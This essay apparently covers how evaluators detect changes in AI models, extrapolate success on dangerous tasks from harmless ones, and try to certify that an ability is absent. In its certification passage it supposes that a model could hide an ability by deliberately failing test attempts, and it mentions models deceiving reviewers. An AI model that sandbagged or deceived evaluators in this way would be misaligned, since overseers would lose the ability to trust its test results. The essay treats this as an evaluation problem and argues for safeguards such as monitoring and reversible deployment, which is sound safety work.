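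An evaluator can notice a change by comparing a model only with its own past results. Suppose an unchanged model typically gives a different result on 4 of 200 questions when she repeats a test. If the mismatches are independent, an unchanged model would produce 12 or more of them in fewer than one in a thousand repeats. If she sees that many, she can conclude that something has changed, but not whether the model has become better or worse.

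A tool that flags cases for an expert to examine can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as the expert's judgment is reliable. The expert also needs to examine a random sample of the cases the tool didn't flag, to learn what it misses. This works well when she can settle each case, for instance by running the code, but she may be no better than the tool at recognizing deception.

Ranking is harder because the order has to hold outside the test. Koyejo warns that it may not if some developers train for a benchmark more than others do. Prediction also requires the scores themselves to be accurate. If every score is 12 points too high, the ranking is still correct, but a company that expects an agent to complete 70% of its repairs will see it complete 58%.

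Prediction also makes a theory of the tasks useful, because the evaluator has to decide which features make a new task similar to the old ones. She still doesn't need a theory of the model. Smolin and Wilder predicted capable models' decisions in new domains and under new wordings from one number per case, without knowing whether the models stored anything like that number.

For tasks that are too dangerous to run, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how success changes on harmless tasks with the same features, then extending the curve. They compare this to estimating the strength of a material without pulling it until it breaks. The trouble is that different curves can fit the same safe results. Suppose a model's success on harmless tasks of up to ten steps fits this rule:

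P(success) = 0.95ⁿ

Here n is the number of steps, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of success is 77% for five steps and 60% for ten. An S-shaped curve like METR's, drawn through those two points, differs from the rule by less than one percentage point at every length from one to ten steps. At 80 steps, the rule predicts 1.7% success and the curve predicts 11%.

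The evaluator can narrow this down with longer harmless tasks. At 40 steps, the predictions are 13% and 22%, and 200 attempts would usually show which is closer. But she can't use the model's behaviour to test whether the predictions carry over from harmless tasks to dangerous ones. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, in which case the harmless tasks would overstate the model's ability on dangerous ones. Or the dangerous task may depend on a feature that she left out. Evidence that the model uses the same internal process for both kinds of task would help.

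Certifying that an ability is absent is harder still, because failures prove very little, while a single success proves that the model can do the task. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts would fail an entire 100-attempt test about 37% of the time. A user who then tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. More attempts would help the evaluator detect lower success rates, but only with the prompts, tools and training she used. Someone else may find better ones, and a model that hides its ability could deliberately fail any number of attempts.

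Researchers once hoped that interpretability would solve this. Nanda mentions the idea of reverse-engineering a model completely enough to be sure it contains no deception, which he considers too narrow a goal for the field. His team can do without such a complete account of the model for the first four uses in the table, but behavioural evidence can't replace one for certification.

Koyejo notes that certificates exist in some regulated fields, such as medical devices and aviation, but that nobody has a general one for AI systems with open-ended uses. Until someone does, a regulator can ask for safeguards that would still work if the model had the ability, such as limited access, monitoring and a deployment the company can reverse.
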